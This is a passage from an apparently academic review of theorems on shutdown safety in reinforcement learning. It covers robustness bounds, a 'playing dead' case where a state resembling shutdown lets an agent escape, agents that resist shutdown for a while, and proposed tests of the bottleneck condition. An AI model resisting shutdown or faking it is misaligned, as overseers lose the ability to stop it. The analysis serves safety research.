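W is the smallest average distance between states that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The weights c_R and c_T add to 1. Two environments are close if every state in each has a close match in the other. Making a wall in corridor u give way one time in a thousand is a very small change by this measure, but d is then no longer a strict bottleneck for x.

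Their theorem states that if an environment is (N, ε)-safe, there is some δ such that every environment within distance δ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided its safe states are more than √δ away from all its other states. Near-optimal agents in the new environment therefore still shut down, in at most N + 1 steps on average.

The proviso excludes states that closely resemble shutdown but let the agent leave, which Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose we add a false home and redirect to it every move that led to h. On each step in the false home, the agent can try to return to s0, and succeeds with probability 0.001. If c_T = 0.9 and the false home has the same reward as h, its distance from h is less than 1% of the distance between s0 and h. But no policy can now reach h from any other state. If we watched the agent for 100 steps after it entered the false home, it would leave in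 fewer than 10% of runs, even if it tried on every step.

The guarantee is also limited because δ may be too small to cover any realistic change, and an agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe. Gunter and colleagues point out that giving every action a 1/N chance of causing shutdown makes any environment safe in their sense, with shutdown taking at most N steps on average, although few people would consider this adequate.

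They prove a second result for a fixed policy, such as a language model whose training has finished. Here a state includes the model's internal representation of its input, and a small change might be a user rewording a request to copy a file. For small enough changes, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by less than the size of the change times

1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · (number of safe states)

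where λ, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the non-safe states that can still lead to shutdown, is closer to 1 when runs last longer. With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability by less than 0.11. With λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100 and the same change gives no useful limit. The measure of change also multiplies any shift in the representations by half the number of states, so in a large state space even slight rewording can count as a large change.

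### Testing the bottleneck condition

None of these works tests the bottleneck condition on trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of Montezuma's Revenge is an argument about what different algorithms can learn, rather than an experiment that varies the rewards and records what agents do.

Whether the argument applies to trained agents could be tested in the eight-state example by training separate agents from s0 with a reward on x, y or z alone, first in the original environment and then with a back door from h to y. Optimal agents turn to y at the door for two of the three rewards in the original environment, but for none once the back door is added. If trained agents still used the door to reach y and z after that change, the bottleneck condition would predict their behaviour poorly, even though the theorem would still be correct for optimal agents.

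A harder test would measure how learned goals extend beyond a bottleneck. Experimenters could train many agents in front of a locked door, then unlock it, place the agents at the door, and record which way they turn. With 100 independently trained agents, the standard error of the share turning toward y would be about 0.05, which is usually enough to tell a two-thirds share from an even split. The experimenters would also need to swap the appearances of x, y and z between groups of agents, because otherwise a preference for y might only mean that y looked more like something the agents learned to value in training.
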